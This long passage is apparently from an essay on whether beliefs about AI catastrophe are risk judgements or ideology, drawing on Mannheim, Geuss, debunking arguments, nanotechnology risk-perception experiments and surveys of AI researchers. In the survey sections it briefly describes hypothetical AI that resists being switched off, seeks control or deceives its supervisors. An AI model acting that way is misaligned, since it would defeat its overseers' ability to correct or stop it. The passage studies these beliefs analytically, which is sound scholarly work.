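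In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim distinguished the "particular" conception of ideology, the suspicion that an opponent's statements disguise an interest, from the "total" conception, which describes a whole way of thinking. If the researcher says that the executive plays down the danger to protect her sales, he is using the particular conception, and he assumes that she would accept the evidence he accepts if she had nothing to lose. Someone using the total conception would ask what concepts people in her position think with, for example whether they can see a technology as anything except a product, and would not need to guess at her motives.

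No single person holds the whole of an ideology in Mannheim's total sense. His example was the working class, whose members each know only fragments of what a scholar might describe as their class's outlook. A similar limit applies to broad labels in the debate about AI, such as TESCREAL, an acronym some critics use for transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements. Even if such a label describes a real tradition, it doesn't establish what a particular researcher believes.

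Mannheim's method also has a drawback, because a scholar who explains every statement by the speaker's situation may be left with no common standard for judging them. Eagleton discusses the objection that critics must stand outside a culture to criticise it, and replies that they can do so from inside by finding its contradictions. The researcher and the executive could criticise each other in this way. The executive already accepts incident reports as evidence about her products, and the researcher already accepts that forecasters should say what would prove them wrong, so each can hold the other to a standard that both accept.

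The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought that sociologists paid too little attention to how ideological language works. American trade unions had denounced the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted their powers, as a "slave labor act", and a group of social scientists cited the phrase as a typical oversimplification. Geertz doubted that union leaders or their members took it literally. He complained that sociologists could explain such a slogan's success only by saying that it deceives uninformed people (the "interest" theory) or excites unreflective ones (the "strain" theory). Geertz suggested that the phrase was a metaphor and might convey something about social life that more measured language misses.

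Coxon's accusation that AI companies are gambling with people's lives is also a metaphor. It implies that a few people are taking a risk for their own gain, that others will bear the loss, and that nobody asked them. A critic can examine each of these claims. But the metaphor does not indicate how likely the loss is, so repeating it is not yet a risk judgement.

### Ideology as a criticism

Some philosophers use "ideology" only as a criticism. Rosen holds that calling something ideological means calling it "false" in a very broad sense, or at least defective. Tommie Shelby, who developed his account to explain racism, has a more specific definition. As Haslanger quotes it, an ideology is a widely shared, loose set of beliefs and unspoken judgements that misrepresents important facts about society and thereby creates or sustains injustice. Cabezas explains that Shelby also considers motives.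 People may adopt an ideology to think well of themselves or to keep a dominant position, and they need not be aware of doing so.

On Shelby's account, a true belief can't be ideological, however convenient it is. The researcher therefore can't use the account to refute the executive. To call her belief an ideology, he must first show that it misrepresents the danger, which is what they disagree about. She faces the same obstacle in calling his belief one.

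Geuss distinguishes three grounds for criticising a belief as ideological: how well it is supported, what function it has in society, and how people came to hold it.

**Support.** Geuss calls this ground "epistemic", and Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, take it to include faults in the processes by which people form and spread beliefs. He describes four typical mistakes, and people on either side of the argument about AI could make any of them:

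- They may present a value judgement as a fact. The researcher does so if he says that science shows AI development must slow down, since science can't show how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.
- They may treat something that people do as a natural process. Anyone who says that superintelligence "is coming", as if it were weather, forgets that somebody has to decide to build it.
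- They may mistake the interest of one group for the interest of all. The executive may assume that whatever speeds up deployment benefits humanity, and the researcher may assume the same about grants for his field.
- They may fail to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. "If we don't build it, a rival will" can become true because the rival hears it and hurries.

Correcting all four mistakes would improve the argument but would not change either estimate. Which estimate is better supported depends on the reasons for each.

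**Function.** The executive's belief helps her company, because a government that shares it will pass fewer rules. The researcher's belief helps his field attract money and recruits. Geuss points out that a belief can keep an arrangement in place without justifying it. People who think their rulers are too ruthless to resist will not rebel, even if they do not think the rulers deserve to rule. Similarly, someone who hates the race to build superintelligence but is sure nobody can stop it may help it continue.

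Critics who call a belief ideology because it supports a social arrangement must also show that the arrangement is unjust, since there is nothing wrong with supporting a just one. They must also explain why a bad function would make the belief a delusion. Geuss answers that a belief is a delusion if people hold it only because they do not know what it does, and would give it up if they found out. That may be true of a belief about who deserves power, but learning what an estimate of risk does is a poor reason to give it up, since an executive who discovers that her optimism is profitable has learned nothing about whether people could control a superintelligence.

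**Origin.** Geuss calls criticism of how people came to hold a belief "genetic", and he is more doubtful about it than about the other kinds. He imagines somebody who behaves virtuously out of vanity and doesn't admit it. The motive is bad, but the behaviour is still right, and the person may have good reasons to continue. So the criticism succeeds only if people who admitted their motive would see that they had no other reason for the belief. The researcher might admit that he would lose friends if he changed his mind, and the executive might admit that changing hers would alarm her investors. To find out whether either has another reason, somebody would have to ask them for it and check the answer.

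### Error, bias, worldview and religion

An error is a single mistaken belief. If the executive thinks that none of her agents has ever deleted a customer's files, a log of one deletion is enough to correct her. A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, such as regularly underestimating how often software fails, and one person can have it alone. An ideology in the descriptive sense is a connected set of beliefs held by a group, and it may contain no errors. Mannheim placed ideology in his "particular" sense between a lie and an error, because people do not mean to deceive anyone but their social position distorts what they say.

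A worldview is the set of background assumptions a person uses to decide which arguments and evidence count. Geuss uses the term for a group's shared beliefs, but members of a group can differ in these assumptions, and opponents can share them. The researcher may count a long chain of reasoning as good evidence, while an equally worried colleague trusts only experiments. The executive may also trust only experiments, while disagreeing with the colleague about the danger.

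Religion involves practices as well as beliefs, and people can share a practice while holding very different beliefs. Geuss notes that peasants in Abruzzi, Italy, in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950 all took part in baptism but could hardly have thought the same things about it. He also distinguishes beliefs about superhuman beings from beliefs that regulate religious behaviour. The researcher's weekly reading group may look like a congregation to a visitor, and a superintelligence would have superhuman abilities. Neither similarity shows that he holds his belief as an article of faith. That would depend on how he responds to contrary evidence.

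### The debunking argument

Critics who call a belief ideological because of its origin often have a debunking argument in mind. Such an argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of somebody who believes a book about events on a distant planet, and then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The reader should stop relying on the book. Applied to a person who holds some belief, p, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

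1. The person believes p because of a cause, C.
2. C does not track whether p is true.
3. The person has no independent support for p.
4. Therefore the person's belief in p is unjustified.

For the researcher, p is that there is a 10% chance of losing control and C is his friendships. For the executive, p is that the chance is below one in 10,000 and C is her company's profits.

Premise 1 is a causal claim and needs evidence. The researcher may have sought out these friends because he was already worried. The executive may have founded her company because she already thought the technology was safe, in which case the belief came before the profits. Even if the friends did cause the researcher's belief, they may have done so by giving him a paper whose arguments convinced him, which would make those arguments part of the cause. A critic could test the premise by checking whether people who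 attended the same reading group but made no friends there came away just as worried. For executives, a critic might check whether those who sell their shares change their minds.

Premise 2 means that C would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Forecasts complicate this, because a future event can't cause a present belief, yet some forecasts are justified. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the present motions of the Earth and Moon explain both the prediction and the eclipse. Korman describes explanations of this type, in which a third factor accounts for both the belief and the fact.

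Rapid progress in AI could be such a factor for the researcher. It draws people into his field, which is how he came to have these friends, and it brings superintelligence nearer. That would connect his belief with the claim that superintelligence will arrive soon, but hardly with the claim that people would lose control of it. The executive's profits are connected with the facts in a similarly limited way. Customers prefer agents that work reliably, so high sales are some evidence about how today's agents behave, but her sales this year would be just as high if a superintelligence ten years from now were going to be uncontrollable.

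Premise 3 is often the weakest, because people can acquire good reasons for a belief that they first adopted for bad ones. Korman imagines a lecturer who checks a class list and finds that all 30 students are called Sam. The list is good evidence of this, even though it is an enormous coincidence. Similarly, the researcher may have been lucky to have friends who were right, and may since have found experiments that support what they told him. But that support has to be independent of C, and it isn't if his friends chose everything he read or taught him the assumptions by which he judges it. Work by people outside his circle would be better evidence, and so would a safety report on the executive's agents by an evaluator her company doesn't pay.

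Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that the belief is unjustified. Korman stresses that debunking arguments can't show by themselves that a belief is inaccurate. By pure chance, events on the distant planet might be just as the novelist described them. A successful debunking argument also doesn't supply a new estimate to replace the one it removes. A researcher who loses his grounds for 10% needs other reasons for whatever estimate he falls back on, even 0%, as the formula from Ord and colleagues implies.

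### The genetic fallacy, and when origins are evidence

Somebody who goes straight from premise 1 to "p is false" commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. The researcher would commit it if he said, "She sells the agents, so the danger must be real." The usual diagnosis is that the speaker has confused how people discovered or adopted an idea with what justifies it. Jong and Visala observe in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* that arguments that use the evolutionary causes of religious belief against it seem at first sight to make this mistake. The argument in the numbered list avoids it because premises 2 and 3 connect the belief's origin with the person's reasons, and the conclusion is about justification.

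The origins of a belief are evidence when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. If an executive publishes her data, other people can check it and her motives matter little. If she only says that the data she has seen is reassuring, they have to ask whether she would have said so even if it weren't. The same applies to a researcher who cites alarming results that his laboratory won't release.

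Origins also matter when they show that someone filtered out contrary evidence. Suppose the researcher, before he met his friends, gave a 10% chance that a certain training method makes models deceive their supervisors. If it does, each experiment has a 60% chance of an alarming result, and if it doesn't, the chance is 40%. His friends send him ten independent papers, all alarming. If they picked the papers without regard to the results, each paper multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 58. The odds start at one to nine, so the probability should rise to about 86%:

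(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4

6.4 ÷ (1 + 6.4) ≈ 0.86

Now suppose his friends send only alarming papers, and so many groups have run the experiment that at least ten such papers would exist whether or not the method causes deception. He would then have received the same ten papers in both cases, so they aren't evidence either way, and he should still think the chance is 10%.

The executive could be misled in the same way. If she also started at 10% and her staff sent her ten papers, all reassuring, she would arrive at about 0.2% unless she knew about the filter. Two people who reason correctly from the papers they have seen can thus end up at 86% and 0.2%, although the published experiments are the same for both. Once they learn about the filter, both return to 10% and then need to see the papers they were not sent.

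### Why a social explanation does not refute a belief

The researcher is likely to explain his own belief by the arguments for it and the executive's by her financial interest, and she is likely to do the reverse. The sociologist David Bloor opposed this habit in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), which set out what he called the strong programme in the sociology of science. He asked sociologists to look for the causes of beliefs, to explain true beliefs as well as false ones, to use the same types of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and to apply the method to sociology itself. Bloor meant that social causes contribute to true beliefs too, not that all causes are social.

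A symmetrical explanation can't show that a belief is false, because an explanation of the same kind would be available if the belief were true. Freedman (2005) calls the strong programme purely descriptive because it is meant to explain why people hold their beliefs, not to judge those beliefs. In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor spoke of its "explanatory causal orientation".

The American physicists who calculated the effects of nuclear bombs worked in secret, among colleagues, for a programme whose leaders wanted its tests to go ahead. A sociologist could cite these conditions to explain both their true belief that a bomb would not ignite the air and their false belief about the yield of the Castle Bravo test. Finding out which belief was correct required studying the nuclear reactions of nitrogen and lithium-7.

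Social causes may still affect how far people should trust a belief. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* goes further than Bloor. It argues that because science is a collective activity, whatever makes it rational should have some basis in its institutions, and sociologists should use those institutions to explain how science differs from non-science. Suppose the researcher's institute pays people to find faults in its arguments and publishes what they find, while engineers at the executive's company lose their bonuses if they delay a release. Both arrangements are social causes of belief, but the institute's is more likely to expose a mistake. If the institute stopped inviting critics and the company rewarded engineers for reporting problems, the company's arrangement would be more likely to expose one. These facts matter to premise 2 of the debunking argument because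 they help show whether a cause tracks the truth.

Bloor's demand that sociologists apply the method to themselves also extends to an outsider who calls both the researcher and the executive ideologists. The outsider too has colleagues, an employer and a reputation to protect. If such ties were enough to discredit a belief, they would also discredit the outsider's diagnosis.

### Four combinations

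A belief counts as a risk judgement because of how a person states, defends and revises it, and as part of an ideology, in the descriptive sense, because of its place among a group's beliefs and values. A belief can therefore be both, only one, or neither.

The researcher's 10% may be both a risk judgement and ideology. Suppose he describes how people might lose control, gives reasons for his number, and says he would halve it if developers found a dependable way to detect deception in their models. He has then made a risk judgement, even though his friends have organised their working lives around the same belief. The executive's figure could also be both, if she had an argument for it and could name an incident that would make her raise it. A risk judgement can be ideology in the critical sense too, at least where the criticism concerns the belief's function, since a carefully argued estimate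 may still help to protect an unjust arrangement.

An insurer's estimate that one coding-agent run in 50,000 will lead to a claim next year is a risk judgement but not part of an ideology. No group's worldview depends on it, and the insurer will revise it when the claims arrive.

The executive's belief would be part of an ideology and not a risk judgement if she could name no finding that would raise her estimate of the risk, and answered every accident report by saying that technology always works out in the end. The same would be true of the researcher's belief if he took accidents as proof that disaster was near and accident-free years as proof that the machines were hiding their intentions.

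Someone who leaves a cinema feeling that robots will one day do something terrible hasn't made a risk judgement and doesn't yet have an ideology. The feeling has no date, likelihood or mechanism attached, and the person doesn't connect it with any group's beliefs.

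## How people come to believe things about technologies they cannot observe

A film can make people afraid of robots that nobody has built, and officials sometimes have little more to go on when they judge a new technology. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first city in the United States to regulate nanotechnology, which means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of it until a university proposed to build a laboratory there, and began the inquiry by asking, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" Kahan, Slovic and colleagues report in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that the city's advisers soon learned the answer, but also learned that scientists were only beginning to understand the effects on health. The city chose precaution despite this uncertainty.

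### Analogies, trends and films

People use analogies to reason about something unbuilt from something they know. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects that if someone uses an AI to manipulate people, each person's own AI assistant will block the attempt like a spam filter. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, took both arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast.

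Each analogy depends on a similarity that the other man could dispute. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is still useful because its owner can delete the message. LeCun's comparison works only if people could recover from a failure, and Yampolskiy says that extinction allows no second chance. Yampolskiy compares controlling a machine to perpetual motion, which physics rules out, but no known law rules out control. He has to rely on the weaker claim that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

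People also extend recent trends, assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes an AI expert who objected to predictions made this way. The expert wrote that extending the trend in computer chips would lead to transistors smaller than physics allows. Every such trend must stop somewhere, but this is reassuring only to someone who has a reason to think the trend in AI will stop before the technology becomes dangerous.

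Vivid events are easier to notice and remember, so people tend to overestimate how likely they are. Films can presumably make people overestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. But films also seem to encourage disbelief among AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam quotes one who was not worried about a rogue superintelligence and likened the idea to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One of Field's experts thought the most common misconception was that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". A scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it, because screenwriters choose plots for reasons unrelated to whether they could happen.

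### Feelings and trust

Psychologists call a quick sense that something is good or bad "affect". Kahan, Slovic and colleagues measured it by asking roughly 1,500 Americans how nanotechnology made them feel, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". They also asked whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. A statistical model that included sex, race, income, education, politics, values, trust in government and prior knowledge explained 18% of the differences in people's views of the risk. Adding their feelings raised this to 29%, and feelings became the strongest predictor. People who worried about nuclear power and global warming also tended to feel worse about nanotechnology. The researchers suspected that many had simply reacted to the word "technology".

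The correlation does not prove that feelings come first, since people who think a technology is dangerous will feel bad about it. But most of these people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology before the survey, so they are unlikely to have worked out its dangers beforehand. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that seeing benefits improved people's feelings about AI more than seeing risks worsened them. If people judge risk by how they feel, a useful product could make them less afraid of its successors.

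People who can't check a claim have to trust somebody. Respondents who trusted the federal government to protect them from technological risks worried less about nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues also cite research in which people more readily believed those who shared their idea of a good life, and were reluctant to disagree with them for fear of losing their support. Relying on others this way is often reasonable, but nobody has a record of success with superintelligence that would show whom to trust.

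People can also easily misjudge what experts think if they take enthusiasm for a technology as a sign that experts see little danger in it. NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), published by the American government's nanotechnology programme, describes a survey of the public and more than 360 leading nanotechnology researchers. The researchers expected greater benefits than the public did in every category, but also greater risks to health and the environment.

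### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people can't worry about everything, so they select dangers that fit their ideas of how society should be organised. People who resent the power of big companies readily believe that factories poison rivers, because this gives them a reason to restrain the companies. People who prize free markets resist the belief because it would justify regulation.

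Kahan and colleagues turned the theory into two scales. One runs from hierarchy, a preference for fixed ranks and roles, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members' needs and may put them ahead of individual interests. They expected egalitarians and communitarians to take environmental and technological risks seriously, and hierarchs and individualists to dismiss them. Hierarchs and individualists have other fears, such as disrupted markets and restrictions on guns. The theory therefore explains why people dismiss risks as well as why they fear them. Applying it only to people who fear a technology turns it into a debunking argument against one side.

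The main criticism is that values predict much less than the theory suggests. When the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg and others tested the theory with questionnaires, they found that worldviews explained only a small part of the differences in how people saw risks. In the nanotechnology survey of 1,500 people, too, the two scales accounted for well under 1% of the differences in views once the researchers allowed for everything else, while feelings accounted for about 11%. Hierarchy slightly increased concern, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

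The theory is also too easy to apply after the event. Kahan and colleagues suspected that Berkeley acted early because so many of its residents were egalitarian and communitarian. That may be true, but if Berkeley had welcomed the laboratory, someone could have explained that just as easily by the city's pride in its university.

Supporters of the theory reply that Douglas was describing groups and institutions, so a questionnaire about personal values is a poor test. They also reply that values may affect risk perception indirectly. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2025) used a survey of 629 people in France to examine whether values affect the characteristics that people attribute to a hazard, and through them how risky it seems. If they do, people who know nothing about a technology, and so attribute no characteristics to it, would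 divide over it only once they learned something about it.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and his colleagues tested that prediction in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) gives the fullest account. A few nanotechnology products were already on sale, but many of the promised applications had not been built.

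In December 2006, 1,862 American adults from an online panel answered about 50 questions, 30 of which measured their values. Roughly 1,500 of them read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. Of these, 53% had heard nothing at all about it before and 28% had heard "just a little". Even so, 89% gave an opinion, with 53% expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks and 36% expecting the opposite.

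The other 350 or so read the definition and two further paragraphs. The first listed benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. They read in the second that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some materials might harm people who inhaled them and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

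Average opinion of nanotechnology was almost identical in the group given information about it and the group given none, because people with opposite values reacted to the information in opposite ways. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, which led some researchers to infer that information would win the public over. The table gives average scores from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

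| | Definition only | Definition and two paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Among people who read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than the other group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among people who read the paragraphs, they were clearly less favourable than the other group. Both groups had read the same text, and nothing in it was about politics or values.

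The effect was small. Each average differed by 0.16 points, about as much as if one person in six had moved one step along the scale. The researchers did not question anyone both before and after reading, so they inferred the movement by comparing the averages of different people. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, and each group was quite small once the researchers sorted them by values. They also used a lenient statistical test that looked for differences only in the predicted direction. The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened too, but not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier poll by the firm Peter D. Hart offers some support. In their own analysis of its data, Kahan and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans differed significantly after hearing about the risks and benefits. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that balanced information can divide people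 than of how much it usually does.

Braman and colleagues also examined why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those familiar with it were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Knowing about nanotechnology could not have reduced these other worries, so Braman and colleagues concluded that something else made these people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology. Individualism was part of the explanation, since individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, as were men and people with more education.

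### The public's views of AI

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI had not become a partisan issue, much as in 2022, although Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists have the public's interests in mind. Americans had seen a lot of information about AI by then, so the result suggests that information does not always divide people by their values.

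The survey result counts against the idea that every new technology must become politically divisive, though the nanotechnology researchers had not claimed this. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the survey asked about AI in general and a respondent may have been thinking of a chatbot. Party membership is also only a rough guide to the values that Kahan and colleagues measured. A proper test would be to give hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians the same balanced text about losing control of a superintelligence and check whether their views diverged.

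### What AI experts know and what they fear

AI researchers know far more about AI than the people in the nanotechnology experiment knew about nanotechnology, yet they disagree at least as widely. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had come through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

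The respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field found that agreement with some statements tended to go together, and described two outlooks:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** AI will have no goals of its own, people can always switch it off if it behaves badly, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts with this outlook tended to want AGI sooner, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.
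- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Both outlooks are worldviews because they shape the questions people ask. Someone who pictures a tool will ask who is using it, while someone who pictures an agent will ask what it wants. But a person can agree with statements from both clusters. Of the experts, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

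Field also asked how well the experts knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew that idea, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

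Field suggests that ignorance of the research may cause much of the scepticism. If so, an engineer who has never met the argument for instrumental convergence assumes that the off switch will work, and would worry more after hearing why an AI might resist being switched off. Alternatively, people who already worry may seek out the research and so learn its vocabulary. Or a third factor, such as a job in AI safety, may produce both the worry and the vocabulary, though the effects of the job are hard to separate from those of recruitment into the AI safety community.

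The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Part of the correlation may be due to the few safety researchers, who tend to know the terms and to be concerned about the risks.

Field's survey included a small experiment that might have distinguished between the two readings. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This does little to refute the idea that knowledge produces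 concern, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and five minutes of reading is too little to learn a field.

People who were more familiar with nanotechnology tended to be calmer about it, but Braman and colleagues had good reasons to doubt that familiarity was the cause. The same caution applies when people who are more familiar with a technology fear it more. Their method could be tried on AI by asking whether experts who know about instrumental convergence also worry more about unrelated dangers, such as nuclear power. If they did, a general tendency to worry would be a likely explanation for the link between their knowledge and their fear of AI.

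The kind of knowledge a survey tests also matters. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which members of the public who knew more about AI were often less apprehensive. But knowing how to use AI is different from knowing an argument that it is dangerous, and anyone who has studied instrumental convergence has met such an argument. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than the other experts about some technical topics in machine learning. A sceptic could therefore use the same survey to argue, with no better evidence, that ignorance of engineering causes the fear.

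A researcher could learn more by teaching the safety arguments and the best objections to them to a random half of a large group of engineers, then questioning everyone a year later. If the taught half were more worried than the other half, knowing more would be one cause of their concern.

### The 3% who named extinction

In a much larger survey, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read and sorted the answers, 3,718 of which appear in the results. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The low figure for existential risk may not mean that researchers are unworried about extinction, because the question asked only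 what worried them most.

Karanam counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. Karanam seems to have put some answers in more than one category, so the share who named either extinction or loss of control was between 4% and about 7%. That is a small minority, but even the most common worry appeared in only slightly more than one answer in ten.

Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction. It is good evidence that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but very weak evidence of how probable they think it is. Suppose 100 researchers all give a 5% chance of extinction and are certain that AI will spread misinformation. None of them will mention extinction if they each name the most likely harm, but all 100 may name it if they multiply each harm's probability by the number of deaths. The same estimate is compatible with any result from 0% to 100%. People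 may also answer with something they read about recently, or with a problem they feel able to help with.

Karanam also suggests that the language of existential risk came from "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology" and has become more mainstream. The share of people who named extinction was about the same in universities as in industry, so the worry is not confined to the companies. But we can't tell from that share whether they had a carefully argued estimate or had picked up a fashionable phrase.

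For years, the main source on how likely AI researchers thought a catastrophic outcome was came from surveys by AI Impacts. The 2022 survey, with typical answers of 5% and 10%, received only 738 replies, from about 17% of those invited. Critics complained that researchers who already worried about AI were more likely to take part. The 2023 survey received 2,778 replies, and according to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias if the same kinds of people keep ignoring the invitation. Field's own survey, with a response rate of 10%, has the same problem. The AI Impacts figures are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the same researchers might well answer differently today.

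### Where the arguments part ways

None of these surveys shows how people argue for their beliefs. Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied this in 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI and break the argument for each into premises, including unstated ones. Two people then checked 200 of these arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

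Under this method, LeCun's spam-filter argument contains a forecast ("People's assistants will be at least as smart as the attacking AI"), a causal claim ("The assistant will block the attack") and a factual claim ("Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs"). The models also searched for definitions and for value judgements, such as that extinction is unacceptable.

To find where people disagreed, Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models were then used to identify the premises that clashed, leaving out any clash that would disappear if another were settled. The table compares how often each type of premise appeared in the remaining disagreements and in the arguments. Definitions make up the small remainder.

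| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and Yampolskiy does not. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were also about forecasts. Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few such arguments to be sure.

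Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and people don't always give the reasons that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what speakers said, which may differ from how they privately reasoned. They point out that long structured debates between worried and sceptical forecasters also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts.

However, they go too far in suggesting that theories based on values would not have predicted this pattern. Kahan and colleagues argue that values influence what people believe about the facts. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who read the same two paragraphs then disagreed about whether nanotechnology's risks outweighed its benefits. If they had explained their views on a podcast, they would probably have talked about what the particles do to people's lungs, and a language model would have recorded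 a disagreement about causes.

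## Arguments that begin "if this were built"

LeCun's argument that people's assistants would block a manipulative AI, and Yampolskiy's that nobody could control a superintelligence for ever, both suppose a machine that does not exist. An argument of the form "if this technology existed, then this would follow" is a speculative conditional. Nobody can plan for an unbuilt technology without such arguments, but they make one mistake very easy. Nordmann (2007) described that mistake in *If and Then*, an attack on nanotechnology ethics. He thought that enthusiasts and critics alike were debating products that might never arrive.

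### The missing premise

One of Nordmann's examples is about mind-reading. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, later separated the technology, the consequence and the issue it raises. With the conclusion added, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that engineers could connect brains directly to machines.
2. People could then use the machines to read minds.
3. Mind-reading would invade privacy.
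4. So lawmakers must protect the privacy of thought now.

The first three steps may be reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that engineers are likely to make such a connection, and soon enough for delay to be harmful. Speakers leave this premise out when they begin with "if" and end by talking as though the matter were settled. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In his most extreme example, somebody begins by asking whether it would be murder to withhold a cure for ageing if one existed, and ends by accusing anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder.

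Nordmann also collected ways of hiding the gap. One is to extend a trend. A workshop noted that paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, about five letters, in 2006. It added that at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another is to make the new technology look like old ones, as the bioethicist Arthur Caplan did when he described farming and plumbing as attempts to transcend human nature. A third is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously.

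Two of these examples now look badly chosen. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary speech. The workshop was too optimistic, but not absurd. Bostrom had asked readers only to consider a possibility, and human-level AI by 2050 no longer seems incredible. Nordmann's logical point still holds, because the workshop gave no reason why the trend should continue. Part of his technical point also holds, because the implants decode the movements people attempt when they try to speak, which is much less than reading their thoughts.

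Nordmann accepts some concern about the future. He approves of how people approached global warming. They first asked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life under water. He also insists that a technology can be physically possible without being technically possible, since people may be unable to build something even if no law of nature forbids it.

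### What Roache and Grunwald dispute

Nordmann's case for leaving speculative issues alone has three main premises:

1. Ethical concern is scarce.
2. People should spend it on issues that are already present or likely to arise.
3. The issues in speculative ethics are neither present nor likely.

He adds that people cannot coherently judge a transformed human being, because they have no standpoint from which to do so. That argument is about human enhancement and has little bearing on whether a machine would be dangerous.

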